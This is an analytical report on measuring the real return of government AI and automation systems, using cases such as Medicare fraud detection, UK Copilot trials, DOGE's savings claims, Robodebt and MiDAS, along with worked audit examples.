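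CMS also argued that focusing on adjusted savings would give investigators bad incentives. A long-established clinic that overcharges a little will usually repay, whereas a criminal with a fake office and an offshore account will not. An agency trying to maximize recoveries would pursue the clinic and neglect the criminal. CMS therefore said it would base decisions about expanding the system mainly on identified savings, and HHS OIG replied that CMS should use adjusted savings.

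CMS has a point about how to manage investigators, but that doesn't make the identified total a return. Stopping a criminal from billing has value, which CMS already counts under lost billing rights, where the adjustment is much smaller. Possible deterrence is worth measuring, but it can't justify counting $142 million in law enforcement referrals when Medicare expects to receive $8 million.

### Recent claims by the US Treasury and the British government

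In October 2024, the US Treasury announced that improved fraud detection, "including machine learning AI", had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. It attributed $1 billion of this to using machine learning to identify check fraud faster. The rest came from other measures, including $2.5 billion from identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions. Someone who read only the headline could easily credit AI with four times as much as the Treasury did.

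The announcement compared the total only with the previous year's. Check fraud was rising sharply at the time, so the Treasury would probably have recovered more money even with the same methods. Staff would also have found some of the bad checks with the older, slower process. The Treasury gave no estimate of either amount and cited no outside audit. It describes the $1 billion as money recovered, which makes the figure more solid than Medicare's identified savings, but machine learning could account for much less than the full amount.

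The British government announced in September 2025 that it had saved a record £480 million from fraud in the year from April 2024, and it partly credited AI and better data-sharing. About £186 million of this related to fraud during the Covid-19 pandemic. Press coverage linked the total to a new AI tool, the Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator, which scans draft policies for weaknesses to fraud. The tool may well prevent fraud in future programs, but it probably could not have recovered loans that the government paid out in 2020. The announcement did not state how much of the £480 million came from AI, so the total cannot be used to calculate a return on AI spending.

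### The same errors outside AI

Savings claims can go wrong in the same ways even when no detection software is involved. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending, published its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By July 2026, the page listed $110 billion from ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compared these entries with federal spending records.

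Many of the errors concerned the baseline. DOGE said it calculated the saving on a contract by subtracting the money already committed from the contract's total potential value, including optional extensions. But agencies often spend less than that maximum. DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings on one Air Force contract after the service lowered its $12.5 billion ceiling by $3.75 billion. The contract continued, and an Air Force official told GAO that the service could raise the ceiling again if needed. CMS made a similar assumption in the first year, when it projected a banned provider's past billing into the future and counted all of it as savings.

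DOGE also took credit for ending leases that were already being terminated when it began, which made up 108 of the 264 on the page. In other cases, the spending moved elsewhere. DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings from another Air Force contract, but the Air Force extended that contract by six months and then gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract for the same work. Medicare spending moved similarly when patients of a banned provider went to another one.

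Some entries represented no actual savings. DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at military clinics, although officials had persuaded it to leave the contract unchanged. GAO also found that the figures omitted the costs of ending contracts early, and that the page gave too little information to verify the method behind 96% of the claimed savings on grants. DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

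GAO also found real savings. In the 21 contracts it examined in detail, agencies had released $77.8 million of committed funds, some of which they could use for other needs. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion from two of those contracts. GAO did not choose the 21 to represent the whole list, so the result can't be used to estimate DOGE's true total. DOGE's page also missed about $50 million that an agency released from an expiring Covid-19 contract, so not all of its errors overstated savings.

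### Designs that measure the difference

An agency can directly estimate what would have happened without its system by using the system in only some places or cases and comparing them with the rest. Economists who study research funding look for comparisons like this that arose by accident. For a system that flags cases, the simplest design is a random holdout. The agency picks some of the flagged cases at random and withholds those leads from investigators for a fixed period, while complaints and ordinary audits continue.

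Suppose a system flags 10,000 cases, and using it costs $10 million more than working without it.

| | Leads sent to investigators | Leads held back |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Average saving per case | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Total saving | $40 million | $6 million |

The headline claim would be $40 million in savings, or $5,000 on each of 8,000 cases, for a return of 4:1. But the agency saved an average of $3,000 even on the cases it held back, because other methods caught some of them. The system therefore added only $2,000 per case, or $16 million in total, for a return of 1.6:1. By holding cases back, the agency gave up about $4 million in savings, some of which it may recover when it releases the leads.

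Chance also affects the result, because a few very large frauds can shift the average substantially. If the standard deviation of the savings is $15,000 per case, the 95% confidence interval for the system's effect runs from about $1,270 to $2,730, which puts the ratio between 1.0 and 2.2. With only 1,000 flagged cases, the agency could not rule out an effect of zero. Medicare's system added 817 leads to the contractors' workload in its second year, so a holdout there would have needed several years of data.

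Officials may reasonably object to leaving suspected criminals alone. They can exempt cases that endanger patients, or the largest cases, as long as they apply the estimate only to the rest. When investigators already have more leads than they can handle, choosing some of them by lottery does little harm.

A holdout can't measure deterrence, because the providers whose leads the agency holds back also know the system exists. A staggered rollout is better suited to measuring it. The agency introduces the system in some regions before others, preferably in random order, and compares total payments. If fraudsters become more cautious where the system is running, payments there should fall relative to the other regions. The main danger is that fraudsters will move to regions without the system, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

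When a system is already running everywhere, an agency can still compare the change after its launch with the change in a similar group the system did not affect. If payments fall by $20 million for a service the system covers and by $8 million for a comparable service it doesn't cover, the estimated effect is $12 million. This comparison is weaker evidence than a random rollout because it assumes that payments for both services would have followed the same trend without the system.

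Medicare came close to having such a comparison. The 2010 law required CMS to start in the ten states with the most fraud by July 2011 and expand nationwide by 2014. CMS instead launched the system everywhere at once, well before the 2014 deadline, because it wanted the full benefit immediately and found it easier to train all its contractors together. Up to three years of payments in the remaining states would have provided a baseline for the savings and deterrence that CMS later found difficult to measure, although the ten states would not have been a random sample and fraud schemes do move between states.

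## Converting staff time saved into money

Most of the savings that governments claim for office AI start as estimates of staff time saved. An agency gives its staff an AI assistant, asks them how much time it saves, and multiplies the answer by the number of staff and their hourly pay. In the British government's largest trial, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that is about 95 hours a year, worth £2,860 if an hour of staff time costs £30. For all 20,000 people with a license, the total would be £57 million a year.

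The £57 million estimate depends on four assumptions: people can estimate how much time they save, survey respondents are typical users, they will keep using the tool at the same rate all year, and every freed minute goes into work worth at least as much as the worker's pay. Even if all four hold, the £57 million is a value placed on time, and the departments would still spend as much on salaries as before.

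### What the trials measured

The 26 minutes come from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Copilot is an assistant that drafts text, summarizes meetings and searches a user's documents within Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Twelve public bodies tried it from September 30 to December 31, 2024. In a survey near the end, users chose a range for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

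That cap is cautious, but users still had to estimate how their day would have gone without the AI tool. The Government Digital Service warned that the time savings were self-reported and that readers should consider them alongside other research on how reliable such figures are. The ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) described the method as "robust" without any such warning.

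The survey was answered by 7,115 people, just over a third of those with licenses. They were probably keener than average, since only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The average time saved falls to about 21 minutes if that inactive fifth saved nothing, and to 9 minutes if nobody outside the survey saved anything, which is surely too harsh an assumption.

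The former Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and studied its own 1,000 licenses more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then made a useful correction by counting the time spent as a loss if someone had thrown away Copilot's output or had only done the task because Copilot was there.

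| Task | Reported hours saved per task | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction, weighted by how often people did each kind of task, removes more than half of the reported saving. It leaves about two hours a week, or roughly 25 minutes a day, for each of the 300 people whose diaries the department could use. That is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, so 26 minutes seems a fair summary of what people who answer such surveys believe they save.

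The time savings reported in the diaries may not be accurate or typical of other users. Of the 300 diaries, 82% came from people who had volunteered for a license. Microsoft's usage data showed that only 30% of the department's license holders used Copilot on an average working day, and that the average user took 1.14 actions a day with it. At that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes to reach the cross-government average. That is plausible for a summary of a long report, but not for most emails.

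The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports faster (under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others) and more accurately. In Excel they took four and a half minutes longer and made more mistakes, although the diaries had shown a saving for data analysis. They finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. But the slides do show that timing a task can overstate the saving when someone will have to redo the work.

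A later evaluation by the Department for Work and Pensions covered 3,549 staff over the six months to March 2025. They saved an average of 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). The evaluation compared users with non-users, which in principle makes its design the best of the British studies. But the department did not allocate licenses at random, relied on what staff reported, and had no data from before the trial, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. People who were already quicker or happier in their jobs may have been more likely to get a license.

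Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2024) made Copilot available to over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies from January to June 2024, and the press reported that it saved them an hour a day. The agencies nominated the participants, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024). Only 831 people answered the survey at the end of the trial.

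The hour a day referred to particular tasks, such as summarizing information or writing a first draft. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights* describes these figures as a likely upper bound because they assume that people do the tasks every day. Only one participant in three used Copilot daily, according to the agency's *Evaluation findings*. Adding up the averages for all nine activities in the survey would give an implausible saving of more than six hours a day.

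No public agency seems to have published a randomized trial of an AI office assistant that measured how much work people produced. The random holdout described for fraud detection would suit licenses well, because departments often have fewer licenses than staff who want them. The Department for Business and Trade came close by giving about 30% of its licenses to randomly chosen staff, but its comparison group consisted of colleagues whom the participants had named. The department could have used a random comparison group without licenses at very little extra cost.

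### What a freed hour is worth

Hourly pay is a reasonable value for a freed hour if the worker spends it on something as valuable as the rest of the job. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned using the time for policy work and strategic thinking, but also for training sessions and a lunchtime walk. The walk may benefit the worker, but an employer can hardly value it at £30 an hour. In the larger British trial, the Government Digital Service could not tell how people had used the time. In Australia, about 40% of respondents said they had moved time to higher-value work, but that share of people gives little indication of how many of the saved hours they moved.

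If the gains were real, colleagues and managers might notice them. When the Department for Business and Trade asked people who worked alongside Copilot users, they said they had seen no improvement in productivity. The department's evaluators also found no robust evidence of improvement, but measuring productivity was not a key aim and they collected little data on it. The Australian trial was more encouraging, since about 65% of managers in the final survey reported a positive effect on their teams' efficiency and quality.

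This is weak evidence either way, because twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, and a manager would struggle to notice a real 6% change in a policy team's output.

Another approach is to calculate how much of the saved time staff must use productively for the license to pay for itself. The Australian Treasury (2025) ran its own 14-week trial with 218 staff. Its evaluators calculated that a mid-level official would need to redirect about 13 minutes a week to higher-value tasks to offset the license cost, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. At the salaries iTnews quotes, this implies a license cost of roughly A$550 to A$660 a year, or somewhat more if the evaluators included pensions and other employment costs.

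The British trial's reported saving of 26 minutes a day comes to 130 minutes a week. A tenth of that is 13 minutes, which is exactly the Australian break-even point. In money, a tenth of £2,860 is £286. The table applies the Australian threshold to the British trial because the British findings do not include a license price. This works only if licenses cost about the same relative to pay in both countries.

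| Who saves time | Average minutes a day | Yearly value at £30 an hour | Share that must become useful work to cover the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves what respondents reported | 26 | £2,860 | 10% |
| The inactive fifth saves nothing | 21 | £2,310 | 12% |
| Only survey respondents save anything | 9 | £990 | 29% |

These thresholds are low, and the Australian evaluators thought the benefits would probably offset the license cost, although they had not measured the time saved and found no noticeable efficiency gain across whole teams. The thresholds also leave out training, integration and support, which can cost a good deal over a system's life. Even so, a regularly used license probably produces useful work worth at least its price. But the headline return of about 10:1 on the license depends on valuing all 26 minutes at full pay. If only a tenth of that time becomes useful,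 the return is 1:1.

### Why the budget seldom falls

Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes a day together free up about one working day, the equivalent of one post. The agency cannot simply cut a post, however, because the time is spread across all seventeen people in pieces of a few minutes. To save money, it has to reorganize the work so that sixteen people can do it, and until then the license adds to its spending.

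The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework 2026* (2026) estimates that AI in the civil service could produce benefits worth £6.3 billion a year, of which £1.1 billion is cost reductions and £5.2 billion is productivity gains. Only about 17% of the estimated benefit would therefore lower costs.

The analysts got these numbers by using a language model to analyse 200,000 civil service job descriptions, so the numbers are estimates of what AI might do, not measured results. One also looks wrong, because the framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. At £30 an hour, 5.2 million hours a year would be worth only £156 million. If the hours are a weekly figure, the £5.2 billion works out to about £19 an hour, which is believable.

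### Benefits that pay rates miss

Defenders of these tools can fairly object that saved staff time can benefit the public without cutting a budget. A caseworker who takes two hours to decide a claim could use 95 freed hours to decide about 47 more claims a year. If there is a backlog, everyone further back in the queue would get an answer sooner, which could easily be worth more than £2,860 to the claimants. Valuing time at pay rates also leaves out other ways Copilot helped some staff. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodivergent users were more satisfied with it than others, and a user with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without fear of missing something.

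The argument is right in principle, and an agency that wants to rely on it can count decisions and measure waiting times before and after it introduces AI. None of the British trials did this. The Department for Work and Pensions has some of the longest queues in government, but its trial focused on corporate staff in central offices. If an agency does find shorter queues and puts a money value on the extra decisions, it shouldn't also add the pay for the hours that produced them, because that would count the same gain twice.

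The other serious objection is that the evidence is old. All these trials started in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. Current models can carry out long tasks by themselves, whereas the Copilot of 2024 mostly produced drafts for someone to fix. Partway through the British trial, Microsoft added agents, which can draw on an organization's own data, but the Government Digital Service left them out of its analysis. The poor slides and spreadsheets of 2024 are therefore a bad guide to what the tools can do now, and the old figures for time saved are probably too low for people who use current systems well.

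Better models may make it easier to tell what happens to the time staff save, though they don't determine it. A manager who can't see a saving of six percent in a policy adviser's day can see when software takes over a whole category of correspondence. Savings of that second kind are easier to count and to turn into fewer posts. Claims about them need new evidence, because figures from surveys about much weaker tools don't apply to the tools of 2026.

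### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 the British government applied this kind of reasoning to the entire public sector. Its *State of digital government review* put "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. In its press release, the government shortened this to "productivity savings" and added that the sum would more than pay for every primary school in the country for a year, so a reader would naturally take the savings to mean cash.

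A minister broke the figure down in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion, reducing fraud for £6 billion and moving services online for £4 billion (the parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding). The government has not published a figure for AI's share. That share can hardly be much more than the £36 billion for automation plus some of the fraud savings, and is probably much less, since ordinary software can automate many routine tasks too. The fraud savings are also open to the same questions about recovery and displacement as those in the Medicare case.

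Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a minister's note to a parliamentary committee. According to the note, officials scaled up an earlier internal analysis of central government, the National Health Service and the police to cover the whole public sector. The note gives a conservative estimate of £36 billion in productivity gains and an upper estimate of £72 billion, with no date for achieving either. It also gives an estimate that using AI to streamline services could reduce current baseline spending by 31%.

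Scaling up an estimate is risky because public sector jobs vary so much. An estimate for officials who process forms may not hold for care workers or refuse collectors. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some easy gains at first, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%.

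The minister was asked what proportion would be cashable and said it was "sizable", but gave no number. As an illustration, if the civil service split of 17% applied to the £36 billion, about £6 billion would be cost reductions. That is a plausible budget measure, whereas £45 billion would be a very ambitious one. The technology site Fudzilla reported that Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs the full amount would be very hard to achieve without substantial cuts in staff or capital spending.

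The Treasury left the £45 billion a year out of the Spending Review of June 2025. Asked why, Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, replied for the Treasury that the figure was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". Later that month, Jones confirmed that the Treasury had made no central assessment of what AI would cost and save in each public service. If the Treasury had expected £45 billion a year, it would surely have included the money in its plans and made such an assessment.

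The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher. Its report *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the "supposed" saving as an example of hype, and warned that such projections damage the government's credibility and demoralize civil servants. Ministers' presentation of the number deserves that criticism, but the underlying analysis may still be useful as a rough guide to where officials should look for improvements.

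The written answer conceded that the gains would need "substantial, bespoke investment", the cost of which the government was still trying to estimate. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate a return ratio from the £45 billion. The government may not be able to provide even current spending figures. *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (UK Parliament, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government told the committee its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital transformation spending by departments and public bodies.

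## Counting the full cost and recalculating the ratio

The cost in a headline claim is often just the contract price, because that is the easiest figure for an agency to find. A working AI system also needs data, computing, staff and upkeep, and the money for these may come from other budgets. Leaving those costs out makes the ratio too high.

### What the contract price leaves out

| Cost | What it covers | Budget that may carry it |
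|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Cleaning, labeling and merging records | Data or IT |
| Integration | Connecting the system to existing software, much of it old | IT modernization |
| Staff and training | Experts who choose the system, and the hours employees spend learning it | Salaries |
| Model and computing charges | Licenses, usage fees and cloud computing | Central IT contracts |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, and comparison groups | Research |
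| Oversight | Human review, security checks, complaints and appeals | Operations |
| Maintenance | Retesting and updating as data and models change | Later years |
| Replacement | Moving data and staff to the next system | The next system |
| Earlier research | The science on which the system rests | Research agencies |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure needed to support it over time. The Army also turned down proposals to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles.

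The cost also depends on the pricing terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, decided to pay by usage for its chatbot platform because it didn't expect heavy use from most employees. Under a flat license, it would have paid as much for an idle account as for a busy one. GSA also tests new versions of the models to see whether they justify their often much higher prices.

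Maintenance costs are hard to predict because a model's accuracy can change with the conditions in which it is used. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a tool to look for disaster damage in aerial images. The tool did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and officials expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images, so someone would have to check it again in each new region. FEMA has since retired the tool. Early retirement raises the annual cost of any system, since $10 million of set-up work costs $2 million a year if the system is used for five years but $5 million a year if it is used for two.

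Human review can be one of the larger running costs. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An employee then reviews the riskiest requests and decides whether to pay, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The program's cost should include the reviewers' time. But the department used to require a face-to-face meeting with every applicant, so the savings should include the cost of any meetings the model replaced.

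Annual fraud on these advances fell from a potential £100 million to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. The model was one of several measures that produced this fall, so its return should include only part of the reduction.

### When past research belongs in the cost

Suppose a government spends $50 million on research that leads to one useful system. An agency can deploy the system for $10 million and expects $30 million in benefits. The return on deployment alone is 3:1, but including the research raises the cost to $60 million and lowers the return to 0.5:1.

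Both ratios are correct. When the agency decides whether to deploy, the $50 million is a sunk cost because the government can't get it back either way, and refusing to deploy would lose another $20 million. But anyone judging whether the research program was a good investment has to include the $50 million, along with whatever the program spent on projects that failed. This is why the DART claim was right to use the whole research bill.

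It is a mistake to use the ratio for one decision to make the other. An agency that announced a 3:1 return on "our investment in AI" would be hiding the research cost. A critic who opposed deployment because the program had lost money would be counting a cost that no longer matters. If the government is considering another round of research, the cost of that round belongs in the calculation because it isn't sunk yet.

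Research costs must also be counted only once. If five agencies each deploy the system at the same cost and with the same benefit, together they get $150 million in benefits for $100 million in costs, a return of 1.5:1. Counting the full $50 million research cost against each agency would make this gain look like a loss. When a company paid for the research, the government normally pays its share through the license price, so adding the company's research budget would count that cost twice.

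Sunk costs shouldn't keep a weak project going either. The US Department of Veterans Affairs bought a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. It retired the tool in January 2023, before putting it into production, because officials found that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. They were right to decide on that basis, regardless of what the department had already spent.

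### What audits have found about cost tracking

Agencies need records of costs and savings to calculate any of these ratios, and recent audits suggest that many don't have them. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said AI costs were hard to understand. The four agencies whose purchases GAO examined did not systematically record what they had learned, even from projects they had dropped. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they don't represent all federal AI, and its review focused more on buying systems than on measuring their savings afterwards.

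EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by twelve national audit institutions, compared how well their governments were prepared for AI. Only 45% of the 11 countries that answered had a clearly defined AI budget. The others mostly paid for AI out of wider digital or departmental budgets, which makes total AI spending hard to determine. In one budget breakdown, 83% of the money went to indirect support for AI connected with high-performance computing. An analyst who counted only direct spending would miss this support, though it would be wrong to charge all of the computing to AI if other users share it.

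Benefits were no easier to verify. While 78% of governments reported productivity gains from AI, only 44% had a way to monitor and evaluate the results of their projects, so some of the reported gains must rest on impressions or isolated measurements. Governments that used indicators concentrated on time saved and efficiency. Only two of the six that described their indicators tracked operational readiness, which includes running costs.

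The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) reported that nobody in Lithuania systematically collected information on the AI projects under way. In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors similarly criticised the European Commission for poor monitoring of EU-funded AI projects and the lack of a quantified investment goal, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*.

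In Britain, the problem goes well beyond AI. The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, told Parliament that managers often lack information on what individual activities cost, because government systems are mostly there to keep spending within budgets (Davies, 2026, *Step change needed in government financial management*). According to WiredGov's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* (2025), an earlier NAO report found that departments know the total cost of running their services, but some can't tell where cumbersome processes and poor data make those services expensive. A department that doesn't know what it cost to handle a case before AI can't calculate what AI saves per case.

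This is partly because often nobody is responsible for a whole service. In *Government services*, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee argued that departments can't fully understand a service's total cost without a senior owner who can see all of it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found the data on digital spending, which exceeds £26 billion a year across the public sector, too poor for informed decisions.

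Davies also asked who was checking that Copilot licenses produced enough extra work to cover their cost. Software used to be an occasional capital purchase, but it is now often an annual charge, so the benefit has to recur every year. The NAO plans to update its work on whether AI is delivering the expected benefits. Its latest findings, published in October 2026 in *DWP's approach to innovation*, include "indications of positive impact" on productivity and customer service from the Department for Work and Pensions' experiments, some of which used AI.

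Some of these systems may be excellent investments, but their owners can't yet prove it. Better records are possible. Officials on Maven, a US military system that uses AI to analyze imagery and identify potential targets, told GAO that they had studied costs over time to build a cost estimate that includes keeping the system running.

### Harm from errors as a cost

Errors wiped out the promised saving from Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the welfare agency checked the earnings benefit recipients had reported against tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual amounts, so the scheme often spread a person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency then demanded repayment unless the person could prove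 otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In its 2015 budget, the government promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years through a package of welfare measures that included the scheme. In 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that amount. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

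The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million. That is a return of 0.42:1. Adding the later compensation lowers it to 0.28:1 and brings the government's net loss to more than A$1 billion.

The refunds only give back money that the government should never have counted as a saving. An analyst can subtract them from the benefits or add them to the costs, but doing both would count them twice. Compensation is an expense for the treasury, but for society as a whole it is a transfer. The loss to society is the harm that people suffered, which the payments probably understate. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the agency had pursued them for debts.

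Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it launched in October 2013 at a cost of about $47 million. The software looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records, and it sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. It sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which many of them no longer checked. If a claimant didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement.

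The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. That rate applies only to the fraud findings, not to all the claims MiDAS handled. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to a $20 million settlement, which alone was more than 40% of the system's cost. State law allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so a falsely accused person who paid in full could bring in five dollars for each dollar in dispute. In a simple payback calculation, these errors would have made MiDAS look like a better investment.

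Both systems were rule-based automation more than modern AI. People wrote the rules, and the software applied them to each case. A good machine-learning model might have made far fewer mistakes, but the cost of its errors would still depend on how many decisions it made, how often it was wrong and how much harm each mistake did.

The same accounting gives a minimum accuracy for any system that accuses people. Let *p* be the share of accusations that are correct, *B* the money collected from each correct one, *H* the harm from each false one and *c* the cost of handling a case. The average gain per accusation is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c*, so the system breaks even when *p* = (*H* + *c*) ÷ (*B* + *H*). If *B* is $2,000, *H* is $500 and *c* is $50, at least 22% of accusations must be correct. If only 7% are correct, as in the cases that Michigan reviewed, the system loses an average of $375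 per accusation. If each false accusation does $5,000 of harm, the required share rises to 72%.

Officials make mistakes too, so the calculation should include only the errors that the system adds. A system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces should get credit for the harm it prevents. Davies made a similar argument about an attempt by Britain's tax authority to find wrongly paid child benefit by matching data, in which "lots of innocent people were dragged into the net unnecessarily". According to Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* (2026), he said the episode should lead to more accurate systems and must not discourage innovation.

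The cost of errors is hardest to establish in war. Maven, whose software comes from the company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, and press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

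### An invented audit

In this invented example, an agency announces that a $10 million AI system has found $100 million in improper payments, a return of 10:1. An auditor corrects the claim one step at a time.

| Step | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Ratio | Final ratio if the auditor skips this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | 100 | 10 | 10:1 | |
| Remove the 40% that staff would have caught anyway | 60 | 10 | 6:1 | 2.6:1 |
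| Keep only the half that the agency collects | 30 | 10 | 3:1 | 3.1:1 |
| Subtract $4 million for harm from errors | 26 | 10 | 2.6:1 | 1.7:1 |
| Count all spending on the system | 26 | 18 | 1.4:1 | 2.6:1 |

The additional $8 million consists of $2 million for preparing data, $2 million for integration and training, $1 million for evaluation, and $3 million for maintenance and for staff who review flagged cases. It excludes earlier research because the auditor is judging only this deployment. The auditor could instead add the $4 million in harm to the cost rather than subtract it from the benefit, which gives 30 ÷ 22, still about 1.4:1. The net gain is $8 million either way.

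The last column, which shows the final ratio if a step is skipped, compares the corrections more fairly than the running ratio does. The first correction's drop from 10 to 6 looks so large only because it comes first. The collection step matters most in this example, since skipping it would leave the final ratio at 3.1:1, more than twice the correct figure. The counterfactual and the full spending matter almost as much. The harm from errors matters least here, though in Robodebt it was enough to turn a saving into a loss.

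The auditor has to measure the collection rate on the additional cases, meaning those that staff would not have caught without the system. Suppose the agency collects half of the full $100 million, but the $40 million that staff would have caught anyway is owed by established businesses that usually pay. If the agency collects 80% of that $40 million, or $32 million, only $18 million of the money collected comes from the additional cases. Subtracting the $4 million in harm from errors leaves a benefit of $14 million and a ratio of 0.8:1, so the system loses money.

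The auditor is unlikely to know any of these numbers exactly, so a range is more honest than a single ratio.

| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that staff would have caught anyway | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the rest that the agency collects | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Harm from errors ($ million) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| All spending on the system ($ million) | 22 | 18 | 14 |
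| Net gain ($ million) | −16 | 8 | 36 |
| Return ratio | 0.3:1 | 1.4:1 | 3.6:1 |

The low case is somewhat unlikely because all its assumptions would have to hold at once, and the high case is equally unlikely. But the central case has little room for error. The system stops paying for itself if the collection rate on the additional cases falls from 50% to below 37%, or if staff would have caught more than 56% of the money without it. Measuring either figure would require a holdout or a similar comparison.

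## Correcting for the choice of successes

The hypothetical audit corrects the figures for one system. A reader also needs to know how many other systems the agency paid for and how this one was chosen for the headline.

Successful projects are more likely than failed ones to be evaluated, to have their results published, and to be mentioned in speeches. Agencies have more reason to evaluate a system they still use than one they dropped two years ago, whose staff have moved on. When an agency evaluates a system, it can usually choose which results to publish, as CMS did when it dropped adjusted savings from its reports. A minister with room for one or two examples in a budget speech will pick the best ones. The public can end up with a badly distorted picture even if everyone involved tells the truth.

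The correction is to divide the total benefits of all the programs, including the failures, by their total cost. Suppose a government funds 20 AI programs at $50 million each. One returns $900 million, three return $60 million each, and the other 16 return nothing.

| What the funder reports | Cost ($ million) | Benefit ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best program | 50 | 900 | 18:1 |
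| The four programs with any benefit | 200 | 1,080 | 5.4:1 |
| The portfolio without ten of the failures | 500 | 1,080 | 2.16:1 |
| The whole portfolio | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1.08:1 |
| The whole portfolio, if the best program's true benefit was half as large | 1,000 | 630 | 0.63:1 |

A funder could get the ratio of 2.16:1 by moving ten failures into a separate "exploratory" budget, although taxpayers would have paid and received the same amounts. The whole portfolio barely breaks even, and that result depends almost entirely on the funder's figure for the benefit of the best program. If that figure is overstated by 10%, the portfolio has lost money.

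The highest estimate in a group is also especially likely to be too high. Suppose all 20 programs truly return 1:1, and evaluators estimate each ratio with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates will average about 1:1, but the highest will typically be around 1.9:1. An agency that publishes only that one will report nearly double the true return, even though no evaluator was biased. The effect is weaker when one program is far better than the rest, but it is a good reason to check the best result more carefully than the others.

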